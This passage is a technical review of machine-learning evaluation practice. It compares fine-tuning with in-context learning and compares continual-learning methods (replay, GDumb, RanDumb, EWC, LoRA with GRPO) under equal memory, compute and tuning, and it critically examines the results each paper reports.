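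With this rule they compared methods on 600 tasks from each of ten datasets, using only CLIP's image network. Average accuracy was 77.2% for a linear probe, 81.0% for full fine-tuning, and between 81.2% and 82.3% for specialized methods. Changing the pretrained model affected accuracy much more than changing the method. With full fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 68.9% for a ResNet-50 to 85.3% for DINOv2.

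Luo and colleagues call the differences among methods other than the probe negligible, partly because their confidence intervals of about ±1 point overlap. But the averages are more precise than that. If each dataset has an interval of about ±1, the mean of ten has one of roughly ±0.3, and testing all methods on the same tasks should make the comparison more precise still. The best method, TSA, beat full fine-tuning on eight of ten datasets, including by 5.6 points on images of fungi. Its average lead of 1.3 points is small but probably not due to chance in the choice of tasks.

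### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

Language models can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Early comparisons suggested that this method, called in-context learning, generalized better than fine-tuning. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same models, model sizes and number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models can also generalize well to data unlike their training examples.

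Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, selected fine-tuning settings without a separate validation set. The model predicts each new example before training on it, and the setting with the best running score wins. They also tested a combination that fine-tunes on prompts containing other examples from the same task and supplies such examples again at test time. Average accuracies over 23 reasoning tasks, with two sizes of the open model Gemma-2, were:

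| Method | 9B, 30 examples | 27B, 30 examples | 9B, about 150 examples | 27B, about 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.8 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| In-context learning | 57.1 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Combination | 68.8 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

In-context learning led fine-tuning with 30 examples but fell behind with 150, even though its scores are the best from several prompt sizes. That lead depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, raised the 9B model's fine-tuning score with 30 examples from 52.8% to 59.1%, above the in-context learning score.

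The combination beat both baselines by wide margins under the same selection rule. Some of its gain may come from larger effective batches, since each training prompt contained several answers to learn from, while plain fine-tuning used one question and answer at a time. But in translation from low-resource languages into English, both forms of fine-tuning did slightly worse than in-context learning, perhaps because the updates damaged a skill the model already had.

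## Continual learning with equal memory, compute and tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing skills, and in continual learning this damage can build up over a sequence of tasks. Papers on specialized methods often report large gains over sequential fine-tuning, which is a very weak baseline. Simple replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data, is a more informative baseline. How well it compares with specialized methods depends on how much old data each method may store, how much computation it may use, and how it was tuned.

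### Accuracy and forgetting

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, write $A_{t,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on the first $t$ tasks. Suppose a model learns three tasks with these results:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 80 | 93 | |
| After training on task 3 | 62 | 78 | 94 |

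Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 78%. Forgetting is usually the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all tasks but the last:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le t<T}A_{t,j}-A_{T,j}\Big).$$

The model lost 33 points on task 1 and 15 on task 2, so its average forgetting is 24 points. Low forgetting is not enough to recommend a method, because a model that reaches only 60% on each task and stays there has no forgetting.

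Many papers also average the accuracy over time. In the example, accuracy on the tasks seen so far is 95%, then 86.5%, then 78%, which averages 86.5%. This average is usually higher than the final accuracy because the model has fewer tasks to retain early in training.

Scores also depend on the type of test. Class-incremental tests are much harder than task-incremental ones, which give the model the task each image belongs to.

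### Penalties, replay and added parameters

Most methods that don't start from a pretrained network penalize changes to important weights, replay earlier data, or add parameters for new tasks.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a well-known penalty method. After each task $k$, it records the parameters $\hat\theta^{(k)}$ and estimates how important each one is. During task $K$ it minimizes

$$\hat R_K(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_i F_i^{(k)}\big(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i^{(k)}\big)^2.$$

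The importance $F_i^{(k)}$ is large if a small change to parameter $i$ would noticeably change the model's predictions on task $k$. With $\lambda=0$, EWC becomes sequential fine-tuning.

Replay methods differ in which examples they store and how they use them. Some generate artificial examples instead of storing real ones. Many add distillation, which trains the current model to match the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. Methods that add parameters can keep the old ones unchanged, but the network grows as tasks arrive.

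Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, compared several methods on handwritten digits that arrive in five pairs:

| Method | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 20.0 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 90.8 |
| iCaRL (replay of 2,000 stored images) | – | 94.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 97.9 |

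A model that always answers with one of the last two digits scores about 20%, so EWC prevented almost no forgetting in the class-incremental test. It did well in the task-incremental test, although several earlier studies had tuned it badly and found that it did poorly there. Van de Ven and Tolias searched a much wider range of hyperparameters and chose values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients are tiny at the end of each task. This makes the importance estimates tiny too, so the penalty has little effect unless $\lambda$ is huge.

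### GDumb

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) introduced a baseline that makes no attempt to learn continually. It works as follows:

1. Set aside memory for $k$ examples.
2. When a labelled example arrives, store it if its class is new or has fewer than $k$ divided by the number of classes so far.
3. If the memory is full, first delete a random example from the class that has the most.
4. When someone needs predictions, train a new network from scratch on the memory alone.

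When memory holds 500 images and there are ten classes, GDumb keeps about 50 images per class. It trains with ERM on this small balanced sample and discards the rest of the stream. A continual learning method that scores lower than GDumb has gained less from the whole stream than GDumb did from 500 images.

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used one fixed set of training settings throughout, with no tuning. In a class-incremental test where each example arrives only once, they compared GDumb with ER-MIR, a replay method that selects which stored examples to revisit:

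| Dataset | Stored images | ER-MIR | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 500 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | 200 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 47.6 | 61.3 |

GDumb also used CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. CutMix may account for some of GDumb's lead on CIFAR-10.

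Some replay methods beat GDumb in some settings. One test split CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, into 20 successive tasks and let methods train on each task's data repeatedly. GDumb's final accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 46.9% for BiC, a replay method that corrects the final layer's bias toward new classes. GDumb could train only on the 2,000 stored images, or 20 per class, while BiC could also train on each task's full data. In an online task-incremental test with a small memory, GDumb scored 60.3% and TinyER, a plain form of replay, scored 68.5%.

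The main objection to GDumb is the computation it needs when predictions are required often. It trains from scratch each time, so a system that has to make predictions after each of 20 tasks would need 20 full training runs. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that GDumb trained in 60 seconds, compared with 449 seconds for a competing method on a faster graphics processor, but the 60 seconds covers only one run.

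### A fixed compute budget

All three researchers later took part in a larger study, *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), which calls GDumb "degenerate but well-performing" because earlier benchmarks had put no limit on computation per step. The study reversed the usual constraints by letting methods store all past data but train for only a fixed number of iterations at each step. The experiments took more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

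One dataset, ImageNet2K, starts with 1.2 million ImageNet photos in memory. Another 1.2 million photos, from 1,000 new classes, arrive in 20 steps of 60,000, either class by class or in shuffled order. The other dataset has 580,000 photos of landmarks in the order in which people uploaded them. Each step allows 400 iterations on ImageNet2K or 100 on the landmarks, with 1,500 images per iteration. At step 5 on ImageNet2K, this amounts to

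$$\frac{400\times1{,}500}{1{,}200{,}000+5\times60{,}000}=\frac{600{,}000}{1{,}500{,}000}=0.4$$

of an epoch, or 40% of one pass over the stored data. By step 20 it is only 25%. A model can therefore store every image and still have no time to revisit most of them.

The baseline trains a pretrained ResNet-50 on samples from the stored data, using the ordinary loss. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues call it "Naive" in most of the paper and "ERM" in their summary of the findings. They conclude that no existing method beats uniform sampling, although sampling each class equally often beat it by 2.5 points on the shuffled ImageNet2K stream. They used this class-balanced version as the baseline from then on. A separate reference, ERM-Naive, is trained only after all the data have arrived, with the accumulated compute budget used at once, so its scores are not a fair target for a continual method.

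More elaborate methods of choosing examples did worse than random sampling. These methods first run the network on three times as many images as they train on, which leaves only half the compute for training. Corrections to the final layer require almost no extra compute, and some helped in the early steps, but none consistently beat the baseline.

Distillation also lost on all three streams. These are average accuracies for the baseline and for one of the best distillation methods:

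| | ImageNet2K, shuffled | ImageNet2K, class by class | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced replay | 55.9 | 64.9 | 35.7 |
| The same with distillation | 54.9 | 64.0 | 26.4 |

The budget for distillation seems slightly too small. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues assume that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a forward pass is one third of an iteration. Distillation adds one forward pass, so $x$ iterations with it use as much compute as $4x/3$ without it, and a budget of 400 should allow 300. They allowed 267 because they counted the extra pass as half an iteration. The missing iterations might explain the one-point gaps on ImageNet2K, but probably not the 9.3-point gap on the landmarks. That gap depends strongly on the budget, and by the last step it was 11.4 points with 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points with 400.

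The result therefore supports simple replay when computation is scarce and storage is plentiful. It provides little evidence about methods that add parameters, which the study left out because most of them require knowing where one task ends and the next begins.

Its argument for unlimited storage is based on cost. At the prices it uses, storing the photo dataset CLEAR costs a few cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. The difference is smaller for ImageNet2K, where storage costs about $10 a month and the whole training run costs $35, so storage would cost more than training after four months.

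### When old data cannot be kept

A hospital may have to delete patients' images after a certain period, however cheap storage is. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks don't represent this situation either. They let the algorithm choose a few examples to keep, but under a privacy rule it can't choose what to delete. Deleting the files may not protect the patients, because a trained network retains information about its data, and other researchers have reconstructed many training images from a network alone. The hospital still has to delete the files, though, and then no method in the comparison can replay real images.

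Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, propose a baseline for this case, called RanDumb. It stores no images and trains no network. Before any data arrive, it draws random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$, and it turns the pixels $x$ of each image into the features

$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\big[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\,\sin(\omega_1^\top x),\,\dots,\,\cos(\omega_D^\top x),\,\sin(\omega_D^\top x)\big].$$

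As images arrive, RanDumb updates the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's features and a covariance matrix $S$ shared by all classes. It assigns a new image to the class with the smallest distance

$$\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a small number that stabilizes the calculation. The matrix accounts for features that vary widely or vary together.

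In the strictest test, one class arrives at a time and each image only once:

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| GDumb | 500 | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | – |
| PEC (a small network for each class) | 0 | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | All | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

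Most continual methods learned features from a single pass that performed worse than random ones. Even joint training reaches only 33.0% on CIFAR-100 in one pass, so the test leaves little room to do better. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues limit their claim to online learning with few or no stored examples. They also found that a linear classifier on a frozen pretrained network beat most methods that kept training the network.

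RanDumb's lead over PEC on CIFAR-100 depends on tuning. Over three values of $\lambda$, its accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 28.6%, and the paper reports the best value for each dataset.

RanDumb stores no images, but it still uses a lot of memory. With 25,000 features, its covariance matrix has 625 million entries. Even if it stores only half of this symmetric matrix, at four bytes per number, it needs about 1.25 gigabytes. The entire CIFAR-10 training set takes up about 0.15 gigabytes uncompressed. The comparison is fair if a rule forbids keeping images, but not if the device is short of memory.

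With 1,000 features, the full matrix takes four megabytes, about as much as 1,300 CIFAR images. At that size, RanDumb's accuracy is about 45% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on CIFAR-100. GDumb uses roughly the same memory to store 1,000 images and reaches 61% and 18%, so it is more accurate on CIFAR-10 but less accurate on CIFAR-100.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Most continual-learning papers tune a method by training on the whole sequence of tasks with many different settings and keeping the best ones. They then report results on the same sequence. The developer of a deployed system can't do this, because they have to choose the settings before the later tasks exist.

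Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, also point out that many papers tune directly on the test data. They propose tuning each method on one dataset, then applying the chosen settings to a different dataset with the same number of tasks and classes per task. For each method, they tried 30 random settings on five class orders, or 150 runs per tuning phase, and tested the best setting on five class orders of the second dataset. The whole study took about 8,000 runs.

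They tested nine class-incremental methods without pretraining, including plain replay. FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO were the newest, and their papers had reported slightly better results than DER (Dynamically Expandable Representation), which adds a new feature extractor for each task. In one experiment, the tuning and test datasets were two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no overlap, each split into ten tasks:

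| Method | Final accuracy, tuning data | Final accuracy, test data | Accuracy over time, tuning data | Accuracy over time, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8 | 44.3 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| BiC | 54.2 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| WA | 54.7 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| PODNet | 55.4 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| DER | 63.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER | 58.4 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| MEMO | 57.9 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

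FOSTER's accuracy over time is significantly worse than that of the older BiC, WA and PODNet. MEMO trails PODNet by only 0.4 points on this measure, well within its standard deviation. Both FOSTER and MEMO have higher final accuracy than all three older methods. BEEF has no score because its training loss became undefined for some seeds. These results only partly support Cha and Cho's description of the three newest methods as significantly worse here than the older three.

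FOSTER had lower final accuracy than DER in nine of ten combinations of tuning data, test data and number of tasks. BEEF trained successfully in only three of the ten, and in one of those it practically tied with DER.

Overfitted tuning is a good explanation for FOSTER's results, because FOSTER's accuracy over time fell by 3.6 points from the tuning data to the test data, while every other method with a score improved. But it can't explain why DER already had the best final accuracy on the tuning data, even when all the methods used their original settings. The small leads over DER in the newer papers may therefore also have depended on the particular classes or code those papers used.

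Naive replay finished 26 points behind DER with the same number of tuning trials. Under this protocol, some differences among specialized methods prove to have been exaggerated, but several of these methods still have a large advantage over naive replay. An exception is iCaRL, which had lower final accuracy than naive replay in eight of the ten combinations, though sometimes by a negligible amount.

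Methods built on a pretrained network had similar problems. EASE nearly tied with the older RanPAC on bird photos but trailed it by about 18 points when Cha and Cho applied the chosen settings to artistic renditions of objects.

DER also needs more memory to reach its accuracy, because its parameter count grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If each of nine later tasks adds a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, the extra networks take up about 400 megabytes, enough for roughly 2,700 uncompressed photos of 224 by 224 pixels. Each method in the table could store only 2,000 photos, so giving plain replay the same extra space would more than double the number it could store. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, includes tests with a unified memory budget. It reports that some methods do much worse under this and other more realistic conditions.

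### Tuning on the first task

A developer may not have a second dataset for tuning that resembles the coming tasks. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of tuning, using five replay methods on four image datasets. The simplest way is to choose the settings on the first task and keep them for the rest. Its accuracy was on average only 0.6 points lower than with tuning on the whole sequence in class-incremental tests, and 0.9 points lower in task-incremental tests.

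Tuning on the first task also takes far less compute than tuning on the whole sequence. With ten tasks and 90 settings, it requires training on a task about 100 times, including the final run, instead of 900 times.

This result tempers Cha and Cho's, since unrealistic tuning did not inflate the scores of these replay methods much on average. The two tests were different, though, because Lee and colleagues kept the same data and changed how much of it the tuner could use, while Cha and Cho changed the data. The small average also hides larger effects that matter when ranking methods. On CORe50, a set of object photos, the replay method DER++ (unrelated to DER) led ESMER, another replay method, by 6.8 points when both were tuned on the whole sequence. With first-task tuning, DER++ trailed by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error.

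*No Forgetting Learning* (2025) and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) both cite the overestimation that Cha and Cho found, and both choose settings on the first task. This responds to the criticism but does not replicate the experiment, which would require tuning the competing methods again and testing them on new data.

*Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) objects to setting aside some tasks for tuning because the final model never learns the classes in those tasks, which would be a serious limitation in a real application. The paper instead uses the same settings for all its datasets. That avoids the problem only if nobody chose the settings using results on those datasets. Cha and Cho tune on a separate dataset, which loses no classes.

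### Class order and the trained layers

Even with equal tuning, the ranking of methods can depend on the order in which classes arrive. Lai and colleagues divided six classes from CIFAR-100 into three tasks and tested all 90 possible orders. One method's accuracy differed by up to 20 points between the easiest and hardest orders. Orders tended to be harder when similar classes, such as apples and pears, fell into the same task.

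Most papers test three random orders, which makes the average imprecise. Lai and colleagues argue that this also biases the average and greatly underestimates the spread, but choosing orders at random does not bias the average. If the 90 results are roughly normal, as the paper reports, a range of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 4. The mean of three orders would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is as large as many claimed improvements. As with few-shot episodes, testing every method on the same orders makes the comparison more precise.

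Lai and colleagues propose testing a method on one easy, one hard and one random class order, which they find by comparing CLIP's representations of the class names. This is a sensible check for a developer who can't control the order and needs to know how badly the method might do.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how many layers are trained. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compares five standard methods in task-incremental tests on five datasets, with 11 task orders each and five settings for how many of the network's layers are trainable. The ranking changed across these settings, so a method that wins when the whole network is trainable may lose when most of it is frozen.

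## Fine-tuning large pretrained models on one task after another

Sequential fine-tuning is considered a weak baseline mostly because of results on small networks. Developers now more often adapt a large pretrained model, sometimes training only a small part of it or using reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. Under plain sequential fine-tuning, the model forgets almost nothing in some of these cases but still loses most of what it has learned in others.

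### LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning

In LoRA, the trainable addition to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

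Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers or actions from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead, is on-policy if the data come from the current model's own attempts. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward $R$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A=\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

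where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from the group.

### Robot control with eight training schemes

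Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, combined LoRA and GRPO to train models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and three suites of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for continual learning in robots. In the spatial suite, the robot picks up a black bowl from different places and puts it on a plate. In the object suite, it puts different groceries in a basket. The long-horizon suite has tasks with several steps.

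Each suite had five training tasks and five held-out ones. After learning from some demonstrations, the model succeeded in 57%, 56% and 83% of attempts on the three suites' training tasks. It then practiced each task for 5,120 or 10,240 attempts before moving to the next.

Two of the eight schemes are the usual reference points, sequential fine-tuning and joint training. EWC again penalizes changes to important weights. Expert replay mixes in stored demonstrations, and dark experience replay makes the model match its own earlier outputs on stored data. Another scheme trains a separate LoRA addition for each task. SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the pretrained layers, and RETAIN keeps only part of each task's weight change. These are the average results over three seeds, with forgetting measured from the success rate just after training on a task:

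| Scheme | Spatial: success | Spatial: forgetting | Object: success | Long-horizon: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Expert replay | 80.2 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| Separate LoRA per task | 79.6 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | −0.6 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 | 2.9 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
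| Joint training | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning did best in all three suites among the seven methods that learn one task at a time. Hu and colleagues did not tune it, but they tuned each specialized method's own settings within a factor of ten of the published values. However, the learning rate and other shared settings came from an existing recipe for plain reinforcement learning, and may suit sequential fine-tuning better than they suit methods that limit changes to the weights.

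Sequential fine-tuning leads separate LoRA additions by only 0.8 to 1.6 points, little more than the noise between seeds. Its lead over EWC is much larger, but is weak evidence of how well EWC could perform. EWC with a penalty weight of zero is sequential fine-tuning, so a wide enough search would have found a setting that scored about 81% on the spatial suite. The search evidently covered only penalties large enough to slow learning, even though there was almost no forgetting to prevent.

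Sequential fine-tuning also raised the success rate on the five held-out spatial tasks from 51.5% to 57.1%, while joint training left it at 51.2%. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when Hu and colleagues varied the camera, the lighting, the robot's position or the task order, or used two other models in other simulators. Doubling the training on the weakest task closed the gap to joint training in the three settings where that gap was largest.

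The tasks may have made this easier, because those within a suite are similar and Hu and colleagues chose training tasks on which the model already had some success. The result therefore applies to improving skills that a model partly has, since GRPO would get no training signal from a task on which every attempt fails.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The same spatial tasks can produce severe forgetting, as Hu and colleagues found when they changed one part of the recipe at a time:

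| Version | Final success | Forgetting | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network instead of the large pretrained model | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The supervised version corresponds to ERM, since it minimizes the average loss on a fixed set of demonstrations. The simple method that did so well uses reinforcement learning, so it is not ERM. It is simple in that it adds nothing to prevent forgetting, but it also depends on a large pretrained model and LoRA. A developer who fine-tunes on demonstrations can't expect the same result.

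The failures also differ in kind. With supervised training, the model learned the early tasks and then forgot them. Its final success rate and the amount it forgot imply that its success rate on the early tasks, measured just after training on each one, averaged at least 91%.

Without LoRA, the same calculation gives at most 50% success just after training, down from 57% before it, so the model got worse even at the task it was being trained on. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues kept the learning rate they used with LoRA, although full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one. The weights moved about nine times as far as with LoRA, measured by the nuclear norm, which adds up the size of the change in every direction.

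Hu and colleagues also tried LoRA with a rank of 512. Its weight changes involved about as many directions as those of full fine-tuning, but it forgot only 0.6 points, so low rank does not explain why the model forgot so little. They suggest that the difference arises because full fine-tuning changes some layers far more than others. The smaller total change under LoRA could explain the result just as well. Searching over lower learning rates for full fine-tuning would help to decide between the two explanations.

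The small network's performance dropped sharply almost at once. It started at 67% but averaged at most 28% just after training on a task. It had 12 million parameters and had learned only from 30 demonstrations, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of broad pretraining.

### Staying close to the original model

For the effect of reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues rely on an explanation from *RL's Razor*, a paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. It found that forgetting goes with the distance between the new model's behavior and the original's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model that chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$ before training and $\pi_\theta(a)$ afterwards, this is

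$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The divergence is large when the new model often does things that the original almost never did. Suppose a robot has three ways to grasp a cup and chooses them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The first fails and the other two work. If the demonstrations show only the third, supervised training might raise its probability to 0.9, with a divergence of about 5.9. In on-policy training, the robot will almost never try the third grasp, so training reinforces the second. Raising the second grasp's probability to 0.9 gives a divergence of only about 0.55, and the robot succeeds about as often.

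Hu and colleagues set the weight of GRPO's optional KL term to zero, so no explicit penalty kept the robot models close to their starting point. If the explanation is right, on-policy data alone must have kept them close.

Studies of language models had suggested that on-policy training is enough to prevent most forgetting. Hu and colleagues disagree, because their model forgot heavily without LoRA even though it still learned from its own attempts. But they kept the same learning rate when they removed LoRA, which weakens this objection. Their supervised comparison changed both the source of the data and the training objective. Supervised training on the robot's own successful attempts would separate the effects of the two.

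LoRA can restrict learning too, but this matters less in reinforcement learning, where an attempt that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit of information. The five tasks together had about 50,000 attempts, and the LoRA additions had about 100 million parameters, which was ample room to store the information from the rewards. A demonstration contains much more information because it specifies every movement.

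### A BERT model that forgot little and learned little

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) tested LoRA with ordinary supervised training on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which learned four text classification tasks in sequence. Over five runs, forgetting averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. However, full fine-tuning had higher final accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

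Adding the forgotten points back to final accuracy gives the accuracy just after training on each task, which averaged about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on average on the standard validation sets of these four tasks. The LoRA model may therefore have had little to forget because it had learned very little.

Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning of BERT but low for LoRA. This is the reverse of the problem in the robot study. A second model, RoBERTa, gave nearly the same results, with a final accuracy of 59.3% for LoRA.

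Pandey argues that LoRA reduces forgetting because it freezes the backbone, not because its updates have a low rank. Forgetting fell sharply once more than 95% of the parameters were frozen, and training only the final classifier had a similar effect. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that these models learned less. EWC had 15.5 points of forgetting but also the highest final accuracy, 67.0%, though on a different set of seeds. It used the largest penalty Pandey tried, so a larger one might do better.

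### Simple replay for language models

Larger language models still forget severely when they learn a long series of tasks from labelled examples, with or without LoRA. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, compared methods on series of four and 15 text tasks, using the language model T5. Their simple replay stores 2% of the data, about 20 examples per task in the longer series, and mixes one old example with every two new ones. Final accuracies were:

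| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| Sequential LoRA | 39.3 | 4.2 |
| EWC | 47.9 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 75.4 | 68.8 |
| Simple replay | 76.9 | 69.1 |
| MoRA | 77.6 | 69.7 |
| SuRe | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| SuRe with averaged weights | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.3 |

O-LoRA gives each task its own low-rank matrices and penalizes overlap with earlier ones. MoRA splits a LoRA addition into many parts and uses only a few for each input. Simple replay beats O-LoRA and performs about as well as MoRA. Hazard and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underestimated replay because they gave the other methods, but not replay, information about when one task ended and the next began.

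SuRe stores the most surprising examples, meaning those to which the model gives the lowest average probability per token. Much of its apparent gain comes from storing an equal number of examples at the end of each task. In a test with 300 stored examples and less frequent replay, accuracy was 70.6% when random examples were stored throughout training. Storing an equal number of random examples at the end of each task raised it to 72.3%, and storing the most surprising ones instead raised it to 73.0%. The choice of examples therefore accounts for 0.7 of the 2.4 points. With random storage, keeping a running average of the LoRA weights added 1.5 points, more than choosing surprising examples did.

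Tuning mattered more than either. When Hazard and colleagues adopted another paper's hyperparameters, SuRe's accuracy on the 15 tasks rose from 72.1% to 77.3%, which is above the figure they report for joint training. But they copied that figure and the scores for both kinds of sequential fine-tuning from earlier work, so those three numbers don't show how well the methods can do with the better settings.

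*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own answers as replay data. After each task, the model answers old prompts again, a scoring rule picks its best answers, and the next stage of ordinary supervised training includes them. The paper tests this on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks including summarizing meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. All methods used the same learning rate.

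For Qwen2.5-7B, average forgetting fell from 13.9 points with sequential fine-tuning to 4.3 with simple replay of 1% of the old data, and to 2.3 with on-policy replay. With 10% of the old data, average forgetting was 1.4 points with simple replay and 0.7 with on-policy replay, and final accuracy was 66.1% and 65.9% respectively. A developer who can store that much data has little reason to prefer on-policy replay, which is more complicated.

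The accuracy figures at 1% should be treated with caution. The paper reports that on-policy replay leads simple replay by 2.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but the eight task scores in the same table imply a lead of only 0.6 points. On all eight tasks, one version of on-policy replay also scores exactly 2.58 points higher on a second model, Qwen3-8B, than on Qwen2.5-7B. Separate training runs would not produce such a uniform difference, so the Qwen3-8B results shouldn't count as a replication until the paper explains it.

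In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replayed the model's lowest-scoring answers instead of its best. Forgetting rose to 3.5 points, more than with simple replay of the same amount of data. They attribute this to the low probability of such answers under the old model. But low-scoring answers are also mostly wrong, and training on wrong answers to old questions should also hurt. Under either explanation, on-policy data alone were not enough here, since the model's own answers helped only after the low-scoring ones were filtered out.

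### Ten biomedical tasks

In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem in medicine, where a model may have to learn from one hospital after another without access to earlier patients' records. They trained T5 on ten public datasets in eight orders. The tasks include answering medical questions, checking scientific claims and finding interactions between drugs. Averaged over the orders, final accuracy was 28.5% for sequential fine-tuning, 48.1% for EWC, 60.3% for simple replay and 76.1% for joint training.

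Replay achieved this with only five stored examples per task. GEM, which uses the same examples to block updates that would increase the loss on them, reached 70.9%. This is a clear gain for a specialized method with equal memory, but the gain didn't carry over to other models. On one task order with shorter training, GEM scored 68.8% with T5, 38.2% with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and 55.6% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

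The best method, at 72.5%, freezes the model and trains separate adapters for each task. This avoids forgetting by design but requires knowing which task each input belongs to. Forgetting is harder to avoid when tasks share parameters. O-LoRA averaged 42.1% and lost between 29 and 44 points to forgetting, depending on the task order, so training only a few parameters doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

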